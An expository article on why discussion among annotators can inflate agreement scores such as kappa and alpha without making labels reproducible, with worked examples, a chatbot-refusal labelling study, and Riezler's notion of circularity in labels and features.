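# Circularity in human annotation: how discussion among annotators raises agreement without making labels reproducible

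## Labelled datasets, agreement scores and reproducibility

Circularity in human annotation, in the broad sense, is agreement among annotators that only reflects rules they share but never wrote down. Annotators label items such as newspaper articles, utterances in a conversation or chatbot replies. Researchers usually check the quality of the labels by counting how often different annotators give the same label to the same item. If the annotators have discussed the task with one another, agreement can be high even though a second team, working from the same written instructions, would label many of the items differently.

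The problem concerns several fields. Content analysis, a method of communication research, has long used annotators to turn newspapers, broadcasts and speeches into data. Computational linguists adopted its agreement measures in the 1990s, when they began to build labelled collections of text for developing and testing language software. AI researchers now ask annotators whether a system's output is correct or harmful, and use the answers to score other systems.

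### From written guidelines to reference labels

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often chatbots comply with harmful requests and how they word their refusals. The study followed the usual course of such work. The researchers sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 AI models and collected 3,200 replies. A person or a machine then had to decide whether the model had complied in each reply.

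A model may announce a refusal and then supply what the user wanted, so Li and colleagues wrote guidelines with three labels. A reply counts as full compliance if it delivers all of the requested output, as partial compliance if it delivers "a recognizable part", and as non-compliance if it does not deliver the output. Annotators read the entire reply and judge it by what it delivers, regardless of what it announces or how helpful it is in other ways. A reply that declines to help with hacking an account but explains how to secure one's own account is therefore non-compliant. The guidelines do not specify how much makes a recognisable part, so a reply with a few general remarks on the forbidden subject might be labelled either partially compliant or non-compliant. Such a reply is a borderline item, meaning one whose label the written guidelines do not settle.

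The team developed the guidelines over three pilot rounds on 20 to 25 replies. After each round, the annotators discussed their disagreements and revised the scheme. Two of the authors then independently labelled 100 other replies and gave the same compliance label to all 100. They occasionally disagreed on finer features, such as whether a refusal contained a moral principle, and resolved those disagreements in an adjudication round, in which annotators or another judge settle disagreements and choose a final label. The final labels are the reference labels, which many researchers call the gold standard or ground truth.

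Li and colleagues next had an AI model, GPT-5.5, label the same 100 replies, and it matched the reference label for compliance on 95. On that evidence they had it label all 3,200 replies and reported that the 16 models had complied, fully or partly, 21% of the time. That result depends on the 100 reference labels, which depend on how two people read the guidelines. If two other people would have read the guidelines differently, both the 95 matches and the 21% figure could change. Researchers measure agreement to find out how much the labels depend on who did the labelling.

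### Calculating an agreement score

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label, but it can mislead on its own because some agreement happens by chance. Carletta (1996) pointed out in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* that two annotators who choose at random between two equally common labels will agree half the time, and with four such labels a quarter of the time. If both give one of two labels to 95% of the items, they will agree on 90.5% by chance. Artstein (2017) gives a more extreme example in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, a set of texts in which about 200 of some 19,000 words belonged to passages where a gene is renamed. Two annotators who each marked 200 words, with none in common, would still agree on 98% of the text.

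Agreement scores correct for this with one formula:

agreement score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the share of items to which the annotators would give the same label by chance. The numerator is therefore the observed agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

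*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information.

| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 20 statements and 50 requests out of 100 items, so observed agreement is 0.70. Annotator A labels 30% of the items "statement" and annotator B labels 40%, so by chance both would choose "statement" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the items and "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.54. The score is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means agreement is roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect.

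This version of the score is Cohen's kappa, which estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label. Krippendorff's alpha pools the labels of all annotators before estimating chance agreement, and it can also handle missing labels, more than two annotators, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. AC1 uses a different estimate of chance agreement, which falls when a single label dominates. Gwet (2008) introduced it in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* as a more stable answer to what statisticians call the paradoxes of kappa. For the table above, alpha is 0.34 and AC1 is 0.45.

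Researchers have argued a good deal about whether to use kappa or alpha. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa takes the annotators' individual habits as its baseline, so a systematic difference between two annotators can raise the score. Artstein and Poesio accept that alpha is better for measuring reproducibility, but they find that the two seldom differ by much in practice and that the gap shrinks with more annotators.

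Kappa and AC1 can differ greatly on the same answers. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846 for a yes-or-no question that annotators answered with yes in only 11.8% of cases. These values imply that pairs of annotators agreed on about 88% of the answers, but that when one annotator said yes, a second said yes only about half the time. AC1 mostly reflects the high overall agreement, while kappa mostly reflects the weak agreement on yes. Artstein and Poesio defend kappa's low value in such cases, arguing that annotators who cannot agree on the rare label have not shown that they can tell the two labels apart.

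The thresholds for an acceptable agreement score are set by custom. Carletta brought into computational linguistics a rule from content analysis that a score above 0.8 is good and one between 0.67 and 0.8 allows tentative conclusions. The rule goes back to a 1980 textbook by the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, who added that the acceptable level depends on how the labels will be used. Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff's description of the 0.67 boundary was "highly tentative and cautious", and that he later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". On a rival scale from medical statistics, scores from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial", so a score of 0.65 is substantial on that scale but too low for even tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, call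 such boundaries arbitrary and without theoretical foundation. That seems right, and it means that crossing the 0.8 boundary, from 0.79 to 0.81, does not in itself make a dataset reliable.

### What reliability covers, and what it leaves out

An agreement score is a measure of reliability, and reliability comes in more than one kind. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, distinguishes three:

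- Stability is the ability of one annotator to label the same items again in the same way.
- Replicability is the ability of different annotators, working independently from the same instructions, to produce the same labels. Hayes and Krippendorff call it reproducibility, the more common word.
- Accuracy is the match between the labels and a trusted standard.

Evidence of accuracy would be the strongest, but it requires a trusted standard, which rarely exists, and where one does there is little point in labelling the items again. Krippendorff therefore treats reproducibility as the kind of reliability to measure. In the refusal study, the agreement between the two human annotators is evidence about reproducibility. The 95 matches out of 100 measure GPT-5.5's accuracy, using the humans' reference labels as the trusted standard, so this figure is only as trustworthy as those labels.

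Artstein explains why researchers use agreement to decide whether to trust labels. They have no independent set of correct labels to compare theirs with, so they test the labelling process instead. If annotators follow written guidelines and work independently, their agreement shows that the process is reliable. Correct labels require a reliable process, because if each item has one correct label, two annotators who disagree about an item cannot both be right. Once the team has shown on a sample that the process is reliable, a single annotator can label the rest.

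Reliability is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Labels are valid if they capture what researchers mean them to capture, and annotators can agree perfectly on invalid labels. Artstein and Poesio compare such annotators to two witnesses who share a prejudice and give the same false account. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, adds that oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement because a crude rule is easy to follow.

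An extreme case is a rule so crude that a computer can apply it. Many researchers detect refusals by searching replies for a fixed list of thirteen opening phrases along the lines of "Sorry, I can't". The search is perfectly reproducible, since it always gives the same labels for the same replies. *CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026) compared it with human labels for replies in a large collection of training examples, and it found 4.1% of the replies that the humans had labelled noncompliant. The comparison is a little unfair because the list was designed for a narrower task, scoring attempts to trick models into misbehaving, but it still shows that perfectly reproducible labels can have very low validity.

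In the same study, Glass and Miron's labelling guidelines count a reply such as "the passage does not say" as noncompliance when the passage cannot answer the question, unless the request itself offers "not enough information" as a possible answer. One of the two authors labelled 450 replies, and a volunteer independently relabelled 150 of them. They agreed on 96.7% of the 150, with a kappa of 0.933. Someone who thinks "the passage does not say" is the best answer to an unanswerable question could accept that figure and still reject the labels as invalid. Glass and Miron conclude from the agreement only that the annotators applied the definition consistently, and they mention that the author who labelled the replies had also written the guidelines.

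### When annotators talk

Annotators may discuss the task at four points in a project.

1. While the team develops the guidelines, annotators label a trial batch, compare their labels and rewrite the rules. Artstein describes this loop as standard procedure: the team writes guidelines, tests agreement, revises, and repeats until the score is high enough for full-scale labelling to begin.
2. In training or calibration, annotators learn the task from the researchers or practise on shared examples. The volunteer who worked for Glass and Miron had a 15-minute coaching session on the labelling platform and then studied the guidelines alone. Other projects train annotators for much longer and talk through many examples.
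3. During labelling, an annotator meets a case that the guidelines do not cover and asks a colleague, or the team agrees on a new rule while the work is under way.
4. In adjudication, annotators go over the items on which they disagreed and settle on one label for each.

Discussion at the first three points can raise the agreement score because it happens before the team computes the score. Adjudication does not affect the score if the team computes it from the labels that annotators gave before they met, as Li and colleagues did. But when a project labels its data in batches, annotators carry what they settled in adjudicating one batch into the next, where it can raise the score as training can.

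Two annotators can thus label every item alone, as the annotators in the refusal study did, and still rely on an understanding they formed together. Their perfect agreement score on compliance has two possible explanations. The three pilot rounds may have produced guidelines so clear that any competent reader would give the same labels. Or the discussions may have given the team a shared sense of what counts as "a recognizable part" of a request, which the guidelines do not convey and another team would lack. The score would be the same in either case. An annotator who had not helped develop or discuss the guidelines could help to tell the two apart, but the study had no such annotator. Researchers who work with labelled data disagree about how much this matters, because they disagree about what an agreement score shows when the annotators have talked.

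## The view that agreement counts only between independent annotators

The strictest view comes from content analysis, where Krippendorff has argued for it most fully. It holds that once annotators have discussed the task, their agreement, however high, is no longer evidence that anyone else would produce the same labels.

When an agreement score shows that two or three people agreed, researchers conclude that other people with the same written guidelines would agree with them too. This inference is sound if the guidelines are the only relevant thing the annotators had in common, because the next team will receive only the guidelines. If the annotators also had a month of meetings together, the meetings may explain the agreement, and the next team won't have had them. No formula can correct for this afterwards, so Hayes and Krippendorff put independent work ahead of any choice between kappa,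 alpha and other coefficients.

### Krippendorff's conditions

In the ATLAS.ti guide, Krippendorff lists what must hold when researchers collect the labels from which they will compute the score. Four of the conditions concern what annotators know and share:

- They all receive identical written instructions, "and only these".
- They work independently and do not communicate about the task.
- Their qualifications are common enough that the researchers could freely replace them with other people.
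- The researchers can communicate to another team any training the annotators received, any understanding they came to share while the guidelines were in development, and the qualifications for which they were chosen.

Krippendorff adds that the sample of items must be large enough to represent the variety of the material, and that two annotators may be too few to represent the people who will have to understand the results.

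The last condition in the list is less strict than the first because it allows training and even shared understanding, provided that another team can acquire them too. In Hayes and Krippendorff's worked example, five annotators were trained and then worked alone to rate how 40 newspaper articles portrayed an election challenger's chances. The two conditions are consistent if documented training counts as part of the instructions. Krippendorff's objection then applies to whatever annotators learn from one another that isn't written down.

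The guide names five practices that make agreement "deceptively" high: choosing annotators who are close acquaintances, choosing annotators who have a stake in the study's outcome, training annotators thoroughly without documenting the training, letting them discuss how to interpret the instructions, and letting them settle uncertainties by consensus as these come up. Much ordinary annotation practice fits this list, including the pilot-round discussions in the refusal study by Li and colleagues.

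Under Krippendorff's procedure, annotators who meet a case that nobody foresaw may propose a new label. The researchers ignore it in the current round and treat it as a suggestion for improving the instructions in the next. The team can still learn from its annotators, but only through changes to the written instructions.

The written instructions also matter even if no second team ever labels the data. Krippendorff wants analysts to be able to use them in reverse, to work out from a label what the item was like. If a team has privately agreed to count a few general remarks on a forbidden subject as partial compliance, someone who downloads the dataset and reads the guidelines will misunderstand those labels, however consistently the team applied them.

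### Artstein and Poesio's three requirements

Artstein and Poesio presented these demands to computational linguists as three requirements taken from a 2004 edition of Krippendorff's textbook. For each one, they named common practices in their own field that violate it.

| Requirement | Common practice that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Complete, clear and usable guidelines, with step-by-step instructions | Adding new rules to the guidelines while labelling is under way |
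| Explicit criteria for choosing annotators, which others could apply | Using experts as annotators, especially long-term collaborators |
| Annotators who work independently | Having annotators discuss their judgements and decide by majority vote, or consult one another about unforeseen problems |

Under the practice in the first row, the new rules end up in writing, but the annotators labelled the early items without them. No single version of the guidelines therefore produced the whole dataset, and a team that follows the final version is repeating a different procedure. Long-term collaborators know the purpose of the research very well and may agree for that reason, whether or not they follow the instructions carefully. Outsiders with the same instructions would find it virtually impossible to reproduce their labels. Artstein later explained the third requirement by saying that agreement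 should come from a shared understanding of the guidelines, whereas discussing particular cases can also produce it.

Artstein and Poesio conclude that any of these practices makes the data "unusable for measuring reproducibility". The labels may still be good, and discussion may even have improved them, but the researchers can no longer show that someone else would arrive at the same ones.

### Doubts about the demands

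Artstein and Poesio say that some of the requirements they set out may not suit computational linguistics. Content analysts draw their conclusions directly from the labelled texts, so a labelled collection resembles the result of an experiment and has to be repeatable. Computational linguists mostly use such a collection to build something else, so it must also be sophisticated enough to be useful, which often requires judgements that few people can make.

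Artstein and Poesio describe two projects that labelled word senses. In one, annotators without training in the theory behind the labels matched words to dictionary senses and agreed on 67.3% of them. The other used professional lexicographers, with arbitration of disagreements, and reached about 95.5%. The projects differed in more than their annotators, so the gap does not measure the effect of expertise alone. Artstein and Poesio also point out that the second project did not truly test reproducibility in Krippendorff's sense. They still think that experts are often the only practical way to get a useful collection, and they accept that other sites cannot replicate the results.

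Artstein and Poesio argue that agreement among experts still gives some assurance that other annotators "chosen from the same population" would produce the same labels. How strong that assurance is depends on the population. If the annotators are professional lexicographers, the claim can be tested because there are plenty of others to recruit. But if the population is the people who attended a particular project's meetings, there is nobody else to choose, so the assurance is empty. The argument is therefore a reasonable defence of using experts but a much weaker defence of unrecorded discussion, and Artstein and Poesio do not use it to defend discussion. They ask researchers to report how many annotators took part, whether they worked independently and whether they relied on the manual alone.

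Artstein (2017) is more openly doubtful about replaceable annotators, calling them "an ideal" that might be workable for very simple tasks. In one study, people with medical training thought a phrase such as "possible early pneumonia" in a patient's record expressed a higher likelihood than lay readers did. Doctors write these records for other doctors, so the trained reading is probably closer to what the writer meant. Choosing annotators who are easy to replace would then have produced worse labels. Annotators within a single group can also differ. Among five who judged the output of a language-generating program, alpha was 0.59 for one pair and 0.80 for another. A project that happened to hire only the second pair would have reported a score at the customary threshold for good reliability.

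### Two teams with the same guidelines

A small model shows how large a gap discussion can create between agreement within a team and agreement between teams. In this model, annotators label 100 items as X or Y, and the two labels are equally common. The written guidelines settle 60 of the items, which every annotator labels the same way, 30 as X and 30 as Y. The other 40 are borderline.

Annotators who never talk have no basis for labeling the borderline items, so they guess. Two of them will agree by chance on half of the 40, so they agree on 60 + 20 = 80 items, and observed agreement is 0.80. Each uses each label half the time, so expected agreement is 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

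Now suppose the members of a team talk to each other and adopt an unwritten convention for each borderline item. The convention is as likely to be X as Y, and each member follows it 90% of the time. Two members agree on a borderline item if both follow the convention (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both depart from it (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so the probability that they agree is 0.82. On average they agree on 0.82 × 40 = 32.8 of the borderline items, which raises observed agreement to 0.928. Expected agreement is still 0.50, so kappa is 0.856. Discussion has raised kappa from a level too low even for tentative conclusions to one that most researchers would call good.

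A second team receives the same guidelines, holds its own discussions and adopts its own conventions. The two teams' conventions happen to match on half of the borderline items, and on those items a member of one team agrees with a member of the other 82% of the time. The conventions conflict on the other half, so the two members agree only when exactly one of them departs from their own team's convention, which happens 18% of the time. Agreement on borderline items therefore averages 50%, the same as for guessing, and kappa between the teams is 0.60, the same as before any discussion.

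If the first team writes its conventions into the guidelines and the second team follows them equally well, any two annotators agree on 82% of the borderline items, whether or not they are on the same team. Kappa between teams is then 0.856, the same as within a team.

The general forms follow from the same steps. Let b be the share of borderline items and q the rate at which members follow their team's convention. Two members of one team agree on a borderline item with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 1 − 2q(1 − q). Hence, inside the team:

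observed agreement = (1 − b) + b[1 − 2q(1 − q)] = 1 − 2bq(1 − q)

kappa = [1 − 2bq(1 − q) − 0.5] / 0.5 = 1 − 4bq(1 − q)

Between teams with separate conventions, agreement on borderline items is one half whatever q is:

observed agreement = (1 − b) + b/2 = 1 − b/2

kappa = (1 − b/2 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1 − b

The difference between the two kappas is b(2q − 1)². It grows with the share of borderline items. It also grows with the team's discipline, slowly at first and then steeply because of the square.

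| Borderline share b | Rate of following q | Kappa inside the team | Kappa between teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.5 (no convention) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.856 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.144 | 0.5 (no convention) | 0.856 | 0.856 |

A team that always follows its conventions gets a perfect agreement score, however many items are borderline. A kappa of 0.856 can come from guidelines that leave 40% of the items open or from guidelines that leave 14% open, depending on whether the annotators share a convention, and a reader can't tell which from the team's own labels. *Locating acts of mechanistic reasoning in student team conversations* (2026), a study whose two annotators refined their scheme together, acknowledges that stronger evidence of reproducibility would need a third annotator who had taken no part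 in the discussions.

### Why chance correction and larger teams do not help

The correction for chance removes only the agreement expected from how often annotators use each label. The conventions leave those frequencies unchanged at half and half, so agreement that comes from the conventions rather than the guidelines stays in the score. Expected agreement is also about 0.50 for alpha and AC1 here, so they give practically the same score as kappa.

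Hayes and Krippendorff define an agreement score of zero to mean that labels bear no statistical relationship to the items. Labels that follow a team's convention do bear one, because members recognise an item as the sort of case they discussed and recall what they decided. Their agreement is therefore better than chance, but the part that comes from the convention is specific to that team, and no calculation on their labels alone can subtract it.

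Adding members to the same team doesn't change its agreement score. With more than two annotators, researchers average agreement over all pairs, and in the model every pair inside the team agrees on 82% of the borderline items, whether the team has two members or twenty. Hayes and Krippendorff consider it a merit of alpha that the number of annotators does not affect it. A bigger team gives a steadier estimate, but only of agreement within that team. Majority voting can make the labels look even more reproducible. If three members each follow the team's convention 90% of the time, the majority follows it 97% of the time, so the final labels hardly vary when the team repeats the exercise. A second team's majority labels would still match them on only half of the borderline items.

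Artstein and Poesio recommend using more annotators, partly to make it less likely that all of them share a deviant reading of the guidelines. This works if the additional people form their readings separately. In the model, adding one outsider to a team of two creates two new pairs with a kappa of 0.60 each, which lowers the average pairwise kappa from 0.856 to 0.685. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports a similar drop, from an AC1 of 0.62 among three experienced annotators to 0.22 in the next round, when a newcomer worked beside two returning annotators. However, that one newcomer may simply have been unusual.

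### When talk does no harm

Discussion is harmless in the model if there are hardly any borderline items, because few labels then depend on a convention. It is also harmless if separate teams would settle the borderline items the same way. If they would do so for a share s of those items, kappa between the teams is 1 − b + b(2s − 1)(2q − 1)². With the figures above, this gives 0.60 when s is one half, 0.73 when it is three quarters and 0.856 when it is 1. Discussion that leads any sensible group to the same answer therefore does produce reproducible labels, but a team cannot tell from its own discussion whether other groups would have reached the same answer.

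The remedy a team can control is to write down its conventions before the labelling that counts. Written conventions help even if the second team doesn't always follow them. If it follows them 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the team that devised them, kappa between the teams is 0.79, most of the way from 0.60 to 0.856.

For *SPOT* (2025), a collection of French online comments, three annotators independently labelled ten difficult cases, discussed their discrepancies and changed the decision rules accordingly. One of the lead authors then labelled the full sample under the final guidelines. To check reproducibility, two additional trained experts independently labelled 500 of the comments, and alpha was about 0.80. If those two knew of the earlier discussion only through the guidelines, the discussion did not invalidate the score, and may well have raised it legitimately by improving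 the guidelines. For the score to show reproducibility, another team would also have to be able to obtain the training the two experts had.

### What the model assumes

The figures depend on simplifications, including the assumption that annotators never make mistakes on clear items. In practice, annotators skip or misread instructions, and discussion can correct the resulting mistakes. The corrected labels would also match those of any other team that read the instructions properly, so the model leaves out a real benefit of discussion.

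The model also makes discussion look better than it is, because it treats each convention as equally likely to favour X or Y. Real teams may lean one way, for example by setting a low threshold for calling something harmful. If one team's conventions favour X on every borderline item and the other's favour Y, kappa within each team is still 0.84, but kappa between the teams drops to 0.40.

Annotators who share a language, a profession or a university course will often lean the same way on a borderline item without discussing it, so this view is probably wrong to suppose that people who have not talked guess at random. If each of them independently picks the same reading 90% of the time, kappa between them is 0.856 with no discussion at all. A rule against communication controls what annotators learn from one another during a project, but doesn't remove the assumptions they already share.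 Artstein therefore asks researchers to draw annotators from a well-defined population, so that they know what assumptions the annotators shared before reading the guidelines. James warns that homogeneous groups of experts may agree closely while amplifying their shared biases, and asks for a record of annotators' backgrounds, training and recruitment.

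## The view that shared expert knowledge makes labelling circular

Experts who learned the same theory share many assumptions before they discuss any items. Riezler (2014), in *On the Problem of Theoretical Terms in Empirical Computational Linguistics*, argues that this can make their labels useless for testing that theory. If researchers use the labels to test a system built on the same theory, a high score does not support the theory, because the experts assumed it when they assigned the labels. Whether the labels could ever have counted against the theory is a separate question from Krippendorff's, which was whether another team would produce the same labels.

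### Measuring with the law under test

The argument comes from the philosophy of physics. Joseph Sneed pointed out in 1971 that physicists can measure some quantities only by relying on the theory in which those quantities appear. Philosophers call such a quantity theoretical relative to that theory. Riezler uses Wolfgang Balzer's definition, in which a term is theoretical in a theory T if every way of determining it presupposes that somebody has already applied T successfully. The same term may be theoretical relative to one theory but not another.

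The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in Physics* (2002) gives the example of Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration. If physicists define force as whatever produces acceleration, and calculate it from mass and acceleration, no observation can contradict the law. To test the law, they need another way to determine the force, such as Newton's law of gravitation.

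Riezler illustrates the circularity with a seesaw, an example borrowed from the philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller. According to the law of the lever, a board balances when weight times distance from the pivot adds up to the same total on both sides. To test this on two children, someone needs a tape measure for the distances and a scale for the weights. If the only scale available is a beam balance, the test is circular, because a beam balance is itself a small seesaw and its readings are correct only if the law holds. A spring scale avoids the circularity because it works by a different law.

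To see what can go wrong, suppose the law is false, and a board balances when weight times the *square* of the distance is equal on both sides. Say Anna weighs 20 kg and Ben weighs 45 kg. They balance when Anna sits 1.5 m from the pivot and Ben sits 1 m from it, because 20 × 1.5² = 45 × 1².

A researcher who believes the usual law weighs Anna and Ben on a beam scale. Each child hangs 0.1 m from the pivot, and the researcher slides a 5 kg counterweight along the other arm until the beam is level. It balances at 0.2 m for Anna, because 20 × 0.1² = 5 × 0.2², and at 0.3 m for Ben. Using the usual law, which is false here, the researcher calculates that Anna weighs 5 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 10 kg and Ben weighs 15 kg. The researcher then tests the law on the seesaw.

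| | Anna: weight × 1.5 m | Ben: weight × 1 m | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam scale | 10 × 1.5 = 15 | 15 × 1 = 15 | The law holds |
| Spring scale | 20 × 1.5 = 30 | 45 × 1 = 45 | The law is false |

The false law passes because the same mistake enters on both sides of the test. A scale with arms of equal length would reveal the mistake. Its beam is level only when the weights are equal, whichever of the two laws is true, so the researcher would get the correct weights and find that the law is false. Riezler holds that a test that presupposes the theory is not an empirical test. This seems too strong, because the harm the circularity does depends on how much of the theory the measurement uses.

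### The same criteria in labels and features

A model trained on labelled examples predicts an item's label from its features, which are the properties of the item that it receives as input. Riezler sees circularity wherever the same criteria underlie both the labels and the features.

Patent search is the simplest case. Patent applicants must cite earlier patents that bear on the invention, and researchers who build search software use these citations as labels, treating an earlier patent as relevant if the new one cites it. The software can then predict relevance from other features, such as whether the two patents belong to the same technical class. Researchers could just as well use the classes as labels and the citations as features, but they cannot use citations as both.

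Human annotators can introduce the same circularity less visibly. Linguists often negate a sentence to distinguish what it presupposes from what it entails. "The neighbour has stopped smoking" presupposes that the neighbour used to smoke and entails that the neighbour doesn't smoke now. "The neighbour has not stopped smoking" still implies that the neighbour used to smoke, but no longer implies that the neighbour doesn't smoke now. If a linguist labels examples with this negation test and then builds the test into a classifier as a feature, the classifier will score well even if the test often gives the wrong answer.

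In Riezler's most extreme case, one person writes a grammar, labels sentences by choosing among the analyses it allows, and then designs the features of a program that has to make the same choices. High accuracy in such a project indicates only "high consistency in the application of implicit knowledge".

Riezler gave no measurements in 2014, but Hagmann and Riezler (2021) did in *False perfection in machine prediction*. They trained a neural network to identify relevant earlier patents. A patent counted as relevant if the applicant or the patent examiner had cited it, or if it covered the same invention in another country. The network's features included two measures of text similarity between patents and, in some versions, the citation data that defined the labels. The F1 score in the table combines the share of relevant patents that the network found with the share of its selections that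 were relevant.

| Citation data in training | Citation data in the test | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100% |
| No | No | 75.9% |
| Yes | No | 0% |

The network trained with the citation data relied only on that data and did not use the similarity of the texts, although text similarity alone was enough for a score of 75.9%. When Hagmann and Riezler blanked out the citation data in the test, the network found no relevant patents. A network given only the applicants' citations, which define part of the labels, scored 83%.

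*Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) reports the same pattern in intensive-care records. Doctors diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly from scores for how well each organ is working, and the liver score depends only on the level of bilirubin in the blood. A network that received bilirubin among its 43 features predicted the liver score with 97% accuracy. When bilirubin was removed from the test data, the network gave almost every patient a score of 0 and was right 76.3% of the time, about the same as always predicting 0. The problem may be widespread, since all but one of the 22 studies in a review of sepsis prediction took their labels from rules of this kind.

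Both studies also describe a way to test for circularity. The researcher fits a generalised additive model, a simple statistical model that shows what each feature contributes, and looks for the smallest set of features that reproduces the labels almost perfectly. If the contributions of all other features then drop to zero, that set probably defined the labels. Bilirubin alone reproduced the liver scores completely, while four other measurements together accounted for only 26% of the variation. The method also works on the predictions of a trained network whose training data is withheld.

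In these cases, a rule assigned the labels and the model received all of the rule's inputs. Human annotators rarely apply a criterion that exactly, so their labels will usually be only partly circular, as with the applicants' citations.

The sepsis labels also show that circularity in Riezler's sense has little to do with reproducibility. Any team with the same records and the same definition would produce identical labels, which would still be circular. Hagmann and Riezler suggest replacing them with doctors' daily judgements of whether a patient has sepsis, because these draw on implicit knowledge. Riezler had treated implicit knowledge as the source of circularity in 2014. The two positions are compatible because circularity depends on whether labels and features share a criterion, and the doctors' unstated criteria are not among the features. Hagmann and Riezler support their suggestion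 with a kappa of only 0.34 between the doctors' labels and the rule's. This is evidence that the doctors were not just applying the rule, but erratic judgements would also produce a low kappa.

### How discussion came to count as circular

The looser sense of "circularity", in which agreement only reflects the annotators' unwritten rules, grew out of the demand for independent annotators. Riezler quoted Krippendorff, and Artstein and Poesio, on that demand and added the explanation that implicit knowledge "is responsible for the high inter-annotator agreement, but hinders reproducibility", and can "in a similar way" make labels circular. Riezler meant knowledge that a community of experts already shares, and treated poor reproducibility and circularity as two separate effects of it.

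Hiippala, Alikhani and colleagues (2019) merged the two effects in *AI2D-RST*. Citing Riezler, they write that discussion of the task among annotators probably generates implicit knowledge, which raises agreement but hinders reproducibility and makes the labels circular. The knowledge now comes from the project's own conversations, and circularity no longer requires a model whose features use the same criteria as the labels.

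In both senses of circularity, a result seems to confirm what the people involved had already assumed, but the two problems need different remedies. Writing down every convention removes the looser problem by making labels reproducible. It doesn't remove the strict one, which arose in the sepsis example even though the definition had been in writing all along.

Hiippala and colleagues add that researchers in their own field, which studies how text, images and layout work together, already acknowledge the problem. They cite Thomas (2014), *Evidence and circularity in multimodal discourse analysis*, but the circularity described there is closer to the strict kind and does not involve discussion among annotators. Analysts often divide a page into clusters, defined as groups of elements that serve a common function. If they then find that elements with a common function sit together on the page,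 the finding only restates their definition of a cluster.

Thomas's counterexample is a toothpaste box sold in several Asian countries. The English instructions tell children to use a pea-sized amount, and a picture beside them shows that amount. The Chinese version is about as far from the picture as the box allows. An analyst who marks clusters by function would probably miss this separation, so Thomas recorded the layout and the function of each message separately and then compared them. Software captured the layout. On the backs of five shampoo and shower-gel packs, only one instruction for use belonged with something in another part of the layout. This close match between layout and function is informative because the procedure could have revealed a mismatch.

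### The AI2D-RST diagrams

AI2D-RST is a collection of 1,000 primary-school science diagrams on topics such as food webs and the phases of the moon. Five bachelor's or master's students of English labelled them. Hiippala and colleagues describe the students as expert annotators, but much of their expertise came from the project, which gave them about ten hours of training, detailed feedback on their first diagrams, and an online tool for asking how to apply the labelling scheme. The students also helped to develop the scheme by discussing particular examples, and the team recorded the results in a written guide.

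Part of the annotators' task was to name the relations between the parts of a diagram using Rhetorical Structure Theory, a theory of how the parts of a text fit together. For example, stages that repeat, as in a life cycle, form a "cyclic sequence", and a title is "preparation" for the diagram below it. After the annotators had finished 355 diagrams, the team sampled 227 relations and asked all five annotators to label each one. Kappa was 0.733 overall but varied greatly between types of relation.

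| Relation | Kappa | Share of all relations in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic sequence | 0.924 | 3.3% |
| Preparation | 0.870 | 5.4% |
| Identification | 0.798 | 43.9% |
| Elaboration | 0.620 | 13.4% |
| Circumstance | 0.449 | 2.9% |
| Contrast | 0.308 | 2.4% |
| Class-ascription | 0.266 | 2.8% |
| Restatement | −0.003 | 0.4% |

The scores for the rarest relations mean little, since a relation as rare as restatement would turn up about once among 227. But rarity does not explain all the variation in kappa, because cyclic sequence and class-ascription are almost equally rare, and one has a kappa more than three times as high as the other.

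Hiippala and colleagues attribute the high scores to relations that are easy to see, such as cycles, and to relations whose uses the guide spelled out. If they are right, much of the agreement should be reproducible, because another team can look at the same cycles and read the same guide. But the annotators had also discussed the examples behind the guide, so the discussions may explain the agreement instead, as in the refusal study. The test was also easier than the real task, because the annotators had to name one highlighted relation in a finished analysis, whereas in the project they had to build the whole analysis.

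The team admits that its procedure breaks several of Krippendorff's principles and that the labels probably "exhibit a degree of circularity". It recommends trying the scheme on annotators without training in the theory, using tasks that avoid the scheme's concepts. Since nobody outside the project labelled the sample, circularity could explain anything from a negligible share to most of the agreement beyond chance.

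The study also contains a small instance of circularity in the strict sense, which the team points out. Software arranged the diagrams by similarity, and they formed clusters that matched the types annotators had assigned, such as cycle or network. But those types were among the 46 features the software used to judge similarity.

### Riezler's three remedies

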